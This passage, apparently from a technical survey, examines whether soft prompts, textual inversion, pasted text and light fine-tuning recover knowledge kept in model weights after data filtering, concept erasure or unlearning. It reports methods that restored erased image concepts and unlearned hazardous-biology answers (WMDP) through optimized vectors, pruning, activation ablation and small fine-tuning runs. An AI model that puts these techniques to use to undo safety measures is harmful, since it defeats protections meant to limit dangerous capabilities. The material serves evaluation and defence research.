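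The weights cannot contain any information about the function, because they were set at random before anyone chose it. The prompt contains all of that information, and it is easy to recover because multiplying p_i by the network's value weights returns y_i. The network provides a general way of averaging, and the prompt provides samples of the function, encoded for that particular network.

Gradient descent can fail to find a working prompt even when one exists. When only the attention weights were random, it found prompts slightly better than the constructed ones. When the embedding and output weights were random too, it learned nothing useful, although the constructed prompts still worked. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to random weights that made the attention scores too large for gradient-based training.

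### How the proofs fit with the limits

Petrov explains that the universality proofs rely on how the user's tokens attend to the prompt. The proofs do not need a prefix to change how those tokens divide their attention among themselves. Hsu and Lai's input is a single token, so there are no relations between tokens to change.

The counterexample in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* involves such relations. Two inputs start with different tokens but end in the same one, and the correct output at that shared token is different for each input. In a single-layer transformer, the shared token interacts with the prompt in the same way in both inputs, so the prompt shifts its output in the same direction. The required outputs are chosen so that no single direction works for both. Such cases are common in language because the right continuation of a word usually depends on the words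 before it.

Petrov and colleagues' construction for whole sequences uses layers designed to compress all the tokens into one number, which later layers look up in the prefix. A real model can combine tokens only in the ways it learned in pretraining. Petrov and colleagues suggest that prompts work in practice by changing how a model processes individual tokens, while the pretrained attention patterns carry information between them. This would explain why prefixes could get small transformers to add one to each digit after sorting but could not get them to count repeated digits.

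The prompts may also be impossibly long. Petrov's upper bound on the prefix length for a sphere of dimension m grows as the permitted error to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). For m = 8, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, or about 6 × 10¹¹³. The bound may be far from tight, and Hsu and Lai's rates are much better. But the proofs also assume exact arithmetic and omit the normalization layers that limit the size of vectors in real models. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) point out in their survey of these theorems, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, that such guarantees "do not imply practical learnability". The theorems therefore do not show that an attacker could write a whole scientific field, which is much larger than a set of test answers, into a soft prompt.

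### How much one vector can hold

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 raw bits. The answer key to 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions takes 2,000 bits, so one vector has room for more than 30 such keys.

A surprising amount of this capacity is usable, though not all of it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov and colleagues optimized one input vector at a time until a frozen language model could reproduce a particular text from it. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. If we assume that each token carries about four bits that the model could not have predicted, the vector held about 6,300 bits, a tenth of its raw capacity and three times the size of the answer key. The limit depended on how unpredictable the text was to the model, not on its length as such, because the vector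 only had to supply what the model could not guess from the knowledge of language in its weights.

A soft prompt that raises a filtered model's score on the questions used to train the prompt proves nothing about the model's weights, because the prompt itself may contain the answers, even if it is only one vector long.

An untrained network can also use information stored in its input. Hsu and Lai cite Wang and Lin (2025), who observed that prompt tuning lets randomly initialized transformers memorize finite datasets. They also cite *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), in which Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings of otherwise random transformers. These networks learned tasks such as modular arithmetic and decimal addition. Zhong and Andreas take this to mean that some algorithmic abilities are present before training and become accessible once the inputs are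 suitably encoded. But the examples of correct sums still had to come from the training data. Their method also allows more changes than a soft prompt does, because it adjusts the vector for every token in the vocabulary and the vectors the network uses to choose its output.

### Holding out questions and scrambling labels

Testing the prompt on questions that were not in its training data rules out memorized question-answer pairs, but not a memorized fact that several questions share. For example, the training set might include "How much does Quellmark's bell weigh?" and the test set "Which bell weighs 412 kilograms?" The questions are different, but the prompt still supplies the answer.

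*Probing via Prompting* reports an experiment in which the trained input almost certainly carried the missing information. Prefixes of 200 vectors were first trained to make GPT-2 label words by part of speech, and the model labelled 94 per cent of words correctly in new sentences. Each distinct word was then given a random label, and a new prefix was trained on those labels. The model still got 74 per cent right, although no pretraining text could have taught it the random labels. Many words in the test sentences had also appeared in the prefix's training data, and the prefix had almost certainly learned their labels. To rule this out, a tester has to keep the tested facts, and anything from which the model could infer them, out of that data.

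The same experiment shows that using a random network as a control can understate how much the prefix learns. With a randomly weighted GPT-2, the prefix scored only 13 per cent on the real parts of speech and 8 per cent on the random labels. With the trained GPT-2, it scored 74 per cent on the random labels. The prefix could learn arbitrary labels, but it needed a network that could already tell words apart.

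A random network can therefore badly underestimate how much a prompt supplies to a trained one. Training a soft prompt on scrambled labels is a useful additional test for a filtered model. If the prompt can teach the model false answers about the target domain as easily as true ones, its success with the true ones is weak evidence of stored knowledge. The filtered control model described earlier remains the better comparison, because it has the general abilities needed to use the information in a prompt.

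### Random vectors instead of trained ones

A soft prompt can also raise scores without containing any information about the task. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tested this by replacing trained vectors with random ones with the same average and spread as the numbers in the model's embeddings. Since these vectors carry no information about the questions or answers, any improvement has to come from abilities the model already had.

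The largest improvements came from language models that had not been trained for conversation but received the test questions in a chat format, which lowered their scores. When random vectors were placed in front of the question, the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 34 to 62 per cent on MATH-500, which contains competition problems, and from 37 to 66 per cent on GSM8K, which contains school word problems. A tester who saw a trained soft prompt produce the same gains might easily have concluded that the prompt's training data had taught the model mathematics.

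Models already tuned to follow instructions had less to recover. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 95.5 per cent on GSM8K without any added vectors, 95.6 per cent with random ones and between 94.7 and 95.1 per cent with three kinds of optimized vectors. Random vectors can also reduce accuracy. Placing them before the question lowered one Llama model's GSM8K score from 86 to 76 per cent.

The paper's explanation is that an unfamiliar vector draws attention away from the text, so the model's predictions for the first few tokens it writes become less certain and it may start on a different line of reasoning. L random vectors among n real tokens receive a share L/(L + n·e^g) of the attention, where g measures how much more attention the real tokens attract on average. With ten random vectors, 90 real tokens and g = 0, the share is 10 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent after another 400 tokens,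 so the disturbance fades as the model writes.

Hsu and Lai found that meaningless vectors can also help during training. Training their small network's weights without a prompt failed completely, because a single attention head with only one token as input cannot compute anything complicated. The same training worked very well when they added a frozen prompt of random vectors and started from random attention weights.

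The right baseline for a trained soft prompt is therefore the average score with the same number of random vectors in the same position. Only the improvement over that baseline reflects what the optimizer learned, and the tester still has to determine whether it learned how to elicit knowledge already in the model or learned the knowledge itself.

### Counting vectors and counting bits

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes measuring how far a model is from a capability, instead of only asking whether a prompt can produce it. The "conditional distance" to a behaviour is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the model's loss below a chosen threshold. When there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which additional vectors stop helping.

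The table gives the losses of a very small language model (70 million weights) on text that was not used to train the prompts.

| Task | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 0.005 |
| Predict moves in chess games | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Predict text like that used in pretraining | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.41 |

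Prompts could not improve the model's predictions of ordinary text, which pretraining had already optimized. Its chess predictions kept improving as the prompt grew to about 512 vectors, but even a larger model with the best loss struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suspects that the models had little hidden ability at chess and that the prompts mostly taught them superficial features, such as how to write a move.

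Nordby also used soft prompts on a small model that its developers had fine-tuned for chat. The fine-tuning had made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. When both the chat model and the original had soft prompts of 64 vectors, the difference in loss between them shrank by about two thirds. This is probably elicitation, since the original model had the ability and fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased it.

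Nordby calls a behaviour "natural" to the model if a single vector is enough to produce it. But Kuratov and colleagues showed that one vector can also carry a long text the model has never seen, so needing only one vector doesn't show that a behaviour is natural. In the repetition task, the model already knew how to repeat things, but the prompt had to tell it which string to repeat, which is probably part of why repeating nine tokens took more vectors than repeating one. A low vector count is better evidence of elicitation when the test covers many independent facts that are missing from the data used to train the prompt.

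Excess description length, a measure from Donoway and colleagues, counts bits of training data instead of vectors, and researchers can apply it to soft prompts by training only the prompt. Suppose a model has learned a subject but answers four-option questions in the wrong format. Its loss is two bits on each of the first 20 training questions, after which it learns the format and answers almost everything correctly, including 1,000 new questions. The excess is about 40 bits, while the answers to the new questions amount to 2,000 bits. The training data could not have contained those answers, so they came from the weights.

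The measure is less helpful when a short rule determines all the answers, as with the bells cast from one mould. A few bits of training data can then supply every answer.

### Plain text in the prompt

A user can also supply information without optimization by pasting a document into the prompt, as in the town guide example. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They argue that unlearning controls what a model retains from training but not what it can do with information it receives later. If a user describes the removed knowledge in the prompt, a capable model can behave as if it had never lost it. This applies even to exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one trained without the data, so it also applies to a filtered model.

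Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs during use. Users of an open-weight model can turn these filters off, so the only remaining obstacles for them are finding the right text and getting the model to use it well.

The second obstacle can be substantial. Petrov describes research on Kalamang, a language with few speakers and a single published grammar book. Tanzer and colleagues (2024) put parts of the book into the prompts of large commercial models, which translated Kalamang almost as well as a human. But Aycock and colleagues (2025) found that the models gained little from the grammatical explanations and relied mainly on the book's example sentences and their translations. A text that explains a subject may therefore teach a model much less of a skill than one with many worked examples, even if a human expert would consider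 both complete.

One sentence in the input is enough to supply a single fact, like the weight of a bell. Supplying a practical skill is harder because the user needs to know which documents matter, and the model has to combine them with abilities it learned from the retained domain. Filtering leaves those general abilities in place, so a more capable filtered model should get more out of the same documents. EleutherAI's open-book tests measure this effect for biology.

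## Textual inversion and image models trained without a concept

An optimized vector can often make an image model draw something that its developers tried to erase after training. In the one reported test on a model trained without a particular subject, the same kind of optimization failed. The model learned to draw it only when researchers changed the model's weights using data that included the subject.

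### How a diffusion model draws

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. During training, an encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent. The training program adds a random amount of noise, and a denoising network tries to predict that noise, ε, from the noisy latent z_t, the noise level t and the caption y. The loss is the squared error

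‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖².

Here ε_θ is the denoising network and c is the text encoder, which turns the caption's token embeddings into vectors that guide the denoising. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps, and decodes the final latent into an image.

### A new word for a frozen model

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion so that users could ask for a particular thing that is hard to describe in a caption, such as their own teapot. The user supplies three to five pictures of it and chooses a placeholder word (S*). The placeholder's embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture".

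Each training step adds noise to pictures from the set and pairs them with neutral captions such as "a photo of S*". Gradient descent then adjusts the embedding of S* to reduce the denoising loss, while the text encoder, the denoising network and all other embeddings stay frozen. Gal and colleagues used 5,000 steps, which took about two hours.

The result is a soft prompt of one vector that works like a word, so the user can ask for "an oil painting of S*" or "S* on the beach". One vector reproduced details that human-written captions of up to 30 words missed, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. It could also capture an artist's style if the training captions had the form "a painting in the style of S*". The frozen network connected the new word to concepts from its earlier training, so it could, for example, generate an image of a learned bowl filled with food.

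The method captures precise shapes less well, and the model could not reliably place two learned objects side by side. Vectors far from those of real words reproduce the example pictures more closely, but the resulting images follow the rest of the prompt less well. Using more than about five pictures pushed the vector further from those of real words and barely improved the likeness. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a related failure, in which the learned word draws so much attention that other objects in the prompt disappear or turn into the learned one.

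In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open-weight image model, a word embedding has 768 numbers and an image latent has 16,384, so the network has to fill in most of the image's detail. But language models have reproduced long texts from a single vector, so the embedding's small size doesn't prove that the concept came from the weights.

### Concepts that survive erasure

Concept erasure is the image-model counterpart of unlearning in language models. A developer alters a trained model so that it stops drawing one concept but can still draw everything else. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes and cats. Before erasure, 96 per cent of the pictures contained the concept named in the prompt. After erasure, 15 to 26 per cent still did when the prompts were ordinary text, and 56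 to 91 per cent did when the prompts used embeddings learned on the altered models.

Embeddings learned on the original model worked much less well on the erased models, at 12 to 41 per cent. Erasure had apparently blocked the usual way of producing the concept, and searching on the erased model found another.

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) investigated why another embedding can so often recover an erased concept. They measured the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Erasing one learned embedding also disabled others for the same concept whose similarity to it was 0.6 or more. But a new search on the altered model found a working embedding whose similarity to the erased one was only 0.3 to 0.4. Textual inversion still succeeded 85 per cent of the time after they erased two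 embeddings found this way, but only 3 per cent of the time after they erased three. They conclude that a concept corresponds to a space spanned by several directions, so deleting one word does not remove it.

Most existing erasure methods do not cover that space. On three narrow classes of object, including garbage trucks, textual inversion succeeded 84 per cent of the time on the original model and 65 to 86 per cent of the time on models altered by five earlier erasure methods. A sixth, STEREO, reduced the success rate to 5 per cent but made the model's pictures considerably worse. Nguyen and colleagues' method reduced it to 12 per cent with little loss of quality.

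### Why this points to suppression

The example pictures show the concept, so the optimizer could in principle have encoded it in the vector. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, provide evidence against this as the main explanation. They ran textual inversion on seven erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. The percentages come from automatic classifiers.

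| Erasure method | What it does | Erased concept recovered by textual inversion | Unrelated concepts still drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Edits the weights that link text to image, using a formula | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | Fine-tunes the layers that link text to image | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | Repeatedly finds and removes embeddings that bring the concept back | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | Fine-tunes the denoising network | 31.8% | 70.4% |
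| STEREO | Searches for inputs that recover the concept, then trains against them | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | Fine-tunes toward the concept, then moves the weights the opposite way | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to make the concept less likely | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The concept returned at rates ranging from under 1 per cent to 71 per cent across the seven models. These rates should have been similar if the pictures and the optimizer had supplied the concept, so success must have depended heavily on what each method had left in the weights. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, in which a model is steered away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, in which the concept itself becomes improbable.

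The methods that best resisted textual inversion also did the most damage to unrelated concepts (last column), and a damaged model may be unable to use a vector that would work on an undamaged one. Damage probably doesn't explain all of the resistance, since the model altered by gradient ascent still drew about half of the unrelated concepts correctly.

Failing to find a concept with textual inversion doesn't prove that the model has lost it. Lu and colleagues added extra random noise at each step as a model generated an image, which sometimes recovered an erased concept, such as a church, when textual inversion had failed. The noise contains no information about churches, and choosing the best of several images, as Lu and colleagues did, adds only a few bits. Nearly all the information needed to draw the church must therefore have come from the model's weights.

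Erased concepts can also return when no one is trying to recover them. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning a model on seemingly unrelated images can bring back a concept erased from it. According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a prompt that looks safe in one test may produce the erased concept when the model starts from different random noise. These cases are better evidence of suppression than textual inversion is, because the user supplies no picture of the concept.

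### Inputs that carry a picture

Other searches on image models are much weaker evidence about the weights because their inputs can contain most of a picture. Weng and colleagues took pictures of an erased concept and ran the generation process backward to find the starting noise for each one. When the erased models generated images from that noise with an empty prompt, the concept appeared in more than 92 per cent of them for all three methods. But, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, the starting noise retained information from the original pictures.

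An older experiment shows that such a rich input can make a network produce images unlike its training data. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) describes a search for the internal codes that would make a face generator reproduce given pictures. Although the generator was trained only on human faces, the search found codes that reproduced cats, paintings and cars reasonably well. The code specified what to render, and the network rendered it using a general ability to produce shapes and colours.

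In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a case that is harder to classify. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the features that responded to the concept, they compared the original model's activity on matched prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a dog. They then added the corresponding activity to the concept-erased model while it generated an image.

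With a few dozen features, cats reappeared in 10 to 81 per cent of pictures, depending on the erasure method, and bicycles in 81 to 100 per cent. Random features of matched strength rarely worked. Most art styles recovered little. Van Gogh's style appeared in at most 15 per cent of pictures and Monet's in none, although the original model produced a recognizable Monet only 47 per cent of the time. Seurat's style was an exception, appearing in 55 to 94 per cent. Some recovered pictures had only the texture or parts of a concept, and Seurat's dots may be unusually easy to restore as a texture.

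The added activity came from the original model, so it contained information about the concept. Shi and colleagues therefore do not establish whether the erased model had retained the concept or assembled it from that activity. Repeating the procedure on a model trained without the concept would not easily settle this, because a separately trained network would probably represent things along different internal directions. Textual inversion avoids this mismatch because it searches for a new vector in each model.

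### A model trained almost entirely on photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model without art and then tried to teach it artists' styles. They started with a collection of photographs with machine-written captions. One filter removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". Another used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to remove images that matched art-related terms. This left 9.11 million captioned photographs.

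Ren and colleagues trained the image encoder, the decoder and the denoising network from scratch. They also replaced Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, which comes from CLIP, with BERT. CLIP's encoder was trained on images as well as text, so it could have brought in visual knowledge of art. BERT is a language model trained only on text, so it may encode the fact that Van Gogh was a painter but has never processed any of his pictures.

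They then ran textual inversion on this model with a set of Van Gogh's paintings. The learned vector did not produce his style, although the same procedure worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Optimizing on the paintings was evidently not enough to give the frozen, art-free model the style in this test, which supports the view that textual inversion mostly selects things a model can already draw.

The evidence is limited, however, because the test covered one artist and the results are sample pictures without scores. Inversion might also work badly on this model for reasons unrelated to art, and a test with photographs of an unfamiliar object would have checked that. Ren and colleagues taught the model to draw a particular barn from seven photographs, but they used DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights, rather than inversion.

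### Copying a style without training

A stronger control used StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without any training, by sharing attention between that picture and the new one. Ren and colleagues used the Contrastive Style Descriptor to score how closely the generated pictures resembled an artist's work. StyleAligned scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the art-free model. Both models had a reference picture as an example of the style, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

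In a further test with five artists, Ren and colleagues added StyleID, another method that needs no training. They compared both methods with an "art adapter", a LoRA trained on an average of 15 paintings per artist.

| Method | Changes weights? | Style score, art-free model | Style score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAligned | No | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | No | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Art adapter | Yes | 0.35 | 0.21 |

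The art-free model did badly only when its weights stayed frozen. With the adapter, it scored higher than Stable Diffusion with the same kind of adapter, so it was not simply too weak to render a painting.

This control has two limitations. Stable Diffusion differs from the art-free model in more than its exposure to art, since it trained on about 600 million images and used 13 times as much computing time. A model of the same size and design as the art-free one, trained on the unfiltered photographs, would have been a better comparison, though even that collection contained little art. The style score is also hard to interpret on its own. The art-free model's 0.22 with StyleAligned equals Stable Diffusion's score when the prompt only named the artist. Some of the style, perhaps the colours, may therefore have carried over from the reference picture.

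### Teaching seventeen styles by changing weights

LoRA was the method that succeeded. For each of 17 artists, Ren and colleagues selected 9 to 50 paintings, about 22 on average, and captioned each with a description of its content followed by "in the style of V* art", where V* was a placeholder. Training ran for 1,000 steps with five pictures per step.

The training loss combined the ordinary denoising loss on the paintings and their full captions with a second term, weighted by 50. For the second term, the style phrase was removed from the caption, and the adapted model was penalized for predicting anything different from the original model. This taught the model to keep the style separate from the content and apply it only when the caption included the style phrase. In tests on restyling existing pictures, adding this term raised the style score from 0.14 to 0.29.

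In the restyling tests, the smallest possible LoRA scored 0.29 and one 64 times as large scored 0.21. Very small changes were therefore enough when made inside the denoising network, much as a minimal LoRA was in Petrov and colleagues' digit-counting task.

When asked to create new pictures, the adapted model had a style score of 0.34, against 0.22 for Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. It followed the content of the prompt slightly less well, scoring 0.21 against 0.26. The style comparison gives the adapter an advantage because it had trained on examples of the artist's work, while Stable Diffusion received only a name. Style also seems to have been measured against the same paintings used to train the adapter, so the score would reward close imitation of them.

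Human judgments were consistent with this. Ren and colleagues showed online workers three reference pictures by an artist and asked which of two other pictures matched the style better. After excluding people who rushed or failed a check question, they had 2,242 answers from 42 participants. The adapted model won 76.2 per cent of comparisons with Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. It won only 31.5 per cent against Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, so a model that had trained on art still had an advantage when it also received an example. Participants chose the adapted model's images as closest to real artworks 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for Stable Diffusion prompted by name.

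Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and interviewed him about the results. He recognized his style "very strongly", particularly in the gradation of landscapes and shapes, and thought people who knew his work would too. He considered the compositions weak.

### Where the styles came from

Ren and colleagues used a data attribution method to retrieve the training images most likely to have contributed to a given picture. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the adapter's training set, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs from the original training data. Ren and colleagues suggest that natural images may already contain the foundations of visual style.

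That may be true, but the attribution results support it only weakly. The method is approximate and relies on similarity between images. A stylized picture of a street will resemble photographs of streets whether or not those photographs contributed to the style.

The model probably learned what things look like from the photographs and the style from the paintings. Twenty-two paintings can convey the style because each one shows much of the artist's palette, brushwork and treatment of shapes. By contrast, 22 pages from a scientific library would leave out most of the science. The model's speed in learning a style is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a filtered language model could learn a technical field.

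For image models, filtering does little to stop someone who has the weights and a few examples. Ren and colleagues warn that restricting training data may not protect artists if a few pictures are enough to copy a style. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current filtering methods offer limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight models.

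### How much art was left

The model's training data still contained some art. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 10,000 images from the unfiltered data and found art in 315, including 36 with paintings. In a sample of the same size from the filtered data, 71 images, or about 0.7 per cent, contained art. These included 38 sculptures, 12 logos, 12 installations and three drawings, but no paintings.

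If the sample is representative, about 65,000 of the 9.11 million images still contained some art. The full set could also have contained paintings, even though the sample had none. If a fraction p of the images contained paintings, the chance of finding none in 10,000 would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000 (the rule of three). At 95 per cent confidence, up to roughly 2,700 images with paintings could remain, or more if the researcher overlooked any in the sample.

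That is still very little art compared with the more than 191 million art images that Ren and colleagues estimate were in Stable Diffusion's training data. A model would probably not learn 17 particular styles from a few thousand paintings by many different artists, and the failures with frozen weights suggest that this one did not. But it could have learned something about paint and canvas in general, which the adapter could then build on. Lowering the upper limit to 100 paintings would require checking about 273,000 images and finding no paintings.

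## Recovering knowledge that unlearning suppressed

Unlearning often leaves a language model's knowledge in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can make that knowledge usable again. In several studies the fine-tuning data could not have contained the answers, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning, much as erased concepts survived in image models. A model trained on filtered data should have no such knowledge to recover. These results are therefore weak evidence of how such a model would behave, but the same tests can help check whether the filtering worked.

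### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text on the target domain. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used unlearning methods. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses biology knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. RMU came out of the same project.

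The developer needs one collection of text on the target domain and another covering knowledge the model should retain. For biology, the first contained research papers and the second contained general Wikipedia articles. With an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues found that general text worked better for the second collection than harmless text on nearby subjects, which risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned.

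Training then reduces a loss with two terms, which Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write as

‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖².

Here h is the model's activations at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model at that layer. The first term pushes the activations for target text, x_F, toward a random vector u, chosen once and scaled to length c. The second term keeps the activations for retained text, x_R, close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term. In one set of runs, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) used activations from layer 7, set c to 10, and trained only the weights in layers 5 to 7.

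Suppose activations had only two numbers, and sentences about two different viruses produced (3, 1) and (−2, 4). If c is 10 and u is (0.6, 0.8), RMU pushes both activations toward (6, 8). The later layers then receive almost the same input for both sentences and cannot distinguish the two viruses. Dang and colleagues show that this makes the scores for possible next tokens partly random, so the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

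*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU reduced the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent.

### Why the facts can remain

A model can reach a low RMU loss without losing any facts, by learning to recognize the target domain and overwrite the activations whenever it appears. RMU trains only a few layers, so weights in the other layers don't change, including any that store facts.

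Łucki and colleagues found evidence that suppressed knowledge remains in the model after unlearning. Setting 0.9 per cent of the RMU model's weights to zero raised its WMDP-Bio score to 54.0 per cent, and deleting weights is unlikely to have taught it biology. Removing certain directions from the model's activations as it ran, without changing any weights, raised the score to 64.7 per cent, slightly above the original model's score. They found those directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, but the directions were averages over many questions, so they are unlikely to have contained hundreds of separate answers.

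### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish removed facts from hidden ones. It uses independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man. The test has four steps:

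1. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Ask it about V.

If unlearning removed the facts, training on T should let the model answer questions about T but leave it at chance on V. If unlearning suppressed both groups in the same way, training on T may also restore access to V. The training data contains nothing about V, so correct answers on V must come from the weights.

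Deeb and Roger define complete removal as I(U(θ); Y) = 0. Y is the correct answer to a question, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the mutual information is zero, even someone who could read the unlearned weights perfectly would have to guess the answer. High accuracy on V proves that the information is still in the weights, but it may remain there even when accuracy is low.

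They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions sorted into unrelated categories, WMDP questions, and invented birthdays. Many WMDP questions overlapped, so they kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. They split these into 628 questions for T and 157 for V.

They compared RMU with gradient difference, which makes the target text less likely while preserving the model's performance on retained text, and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, they allowed unlearning to reduce accuracy on retained questions by at most 5 per cent. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the later training and testing used multiple-choice questions.

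Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods. Accuracy on V after training on T was still high when they applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 per cent.

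The recovery rate includes some credit for guessing. If the original model scored 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 52.8 per cent. Blind guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model would have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above that baseline, or 79 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

In a control test, a model that had never learned the invented birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent on V after training on T, so T and V shared very little information. For the other facts, the argument depends on how well Deeb and Roger removed overlaps between T and V.

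The birthdays were also the only case where unlearning seemed to work. The model had learned them through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. The recovery rate was high for RMU. For the other two methods it was below 35 per cent, so the model got at most 35 per cent of V right, close to the control. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, in which case benchmarks built on invented facts make unlearning look too effective. An earlier version of their paper reported that the birthdays were recovered too, but the dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays, and the result changed when they corrected this.

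The test could miss facts that a model hides one by one, because training on some of them would reveal only those. To check this, Deeb and Roger made a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and training on some of them raised it to 83 per cent. The test worked in this artificial case, though results may differ in natural ones. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

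### Recovery on small budgets

Łucki and colleagues showed that very little fine-tuning can be enough to recover suppressed knowledge. They compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make chosen answers less likely, and with ordinary training to refuse questions. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in per cent. The original model scored 64.4.

| Protection | Before fine-tuning | After 5 target-domain examples | After 10 retained-domain examples |
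|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

With the ten retained-domain examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten examples on other subjects could not have taught it that much hazardous biology, so this is strong evidence that they elicited knowledge the model already had. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. By this measure, RMU was no more robust than refusal training, which isn't designed to remove knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also undo circuit breaking, a related method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material.

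In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on a small amount of public background text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. GPT-4 graded the models' written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 originally, between 1 and 1.67 after three kinds of unlearning, and between 5.08 and 5.2 after the fine-tuning. Some of this improvement may come from the model writing fluently again, since unlearned models can produce garbled text.

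An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that related text brings knowledge back because unlearning can make two names less likely without breaking the association between them. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, unlearned the lists, then fine-tuned the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in all 100 tests after 17 fine-tuning steps. With three appearances it did so in 23 tests, and with one appearance in none.

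In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used soft prompts instead of fine-tuning to recover knowledge from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 19 of 55 questions about the books correctly and the altered one answered 2. With the best optimized vectors, the altered model answered 17. The vectors were optimized to make the model begin its reply willingly, and the target text didn't include the answer. Vectors optimized on a quarter of the questions also worked on 28.6 per cent of the rest, and one vector did at least as well as twenty, so the vectors probably weren't supplying the facts.

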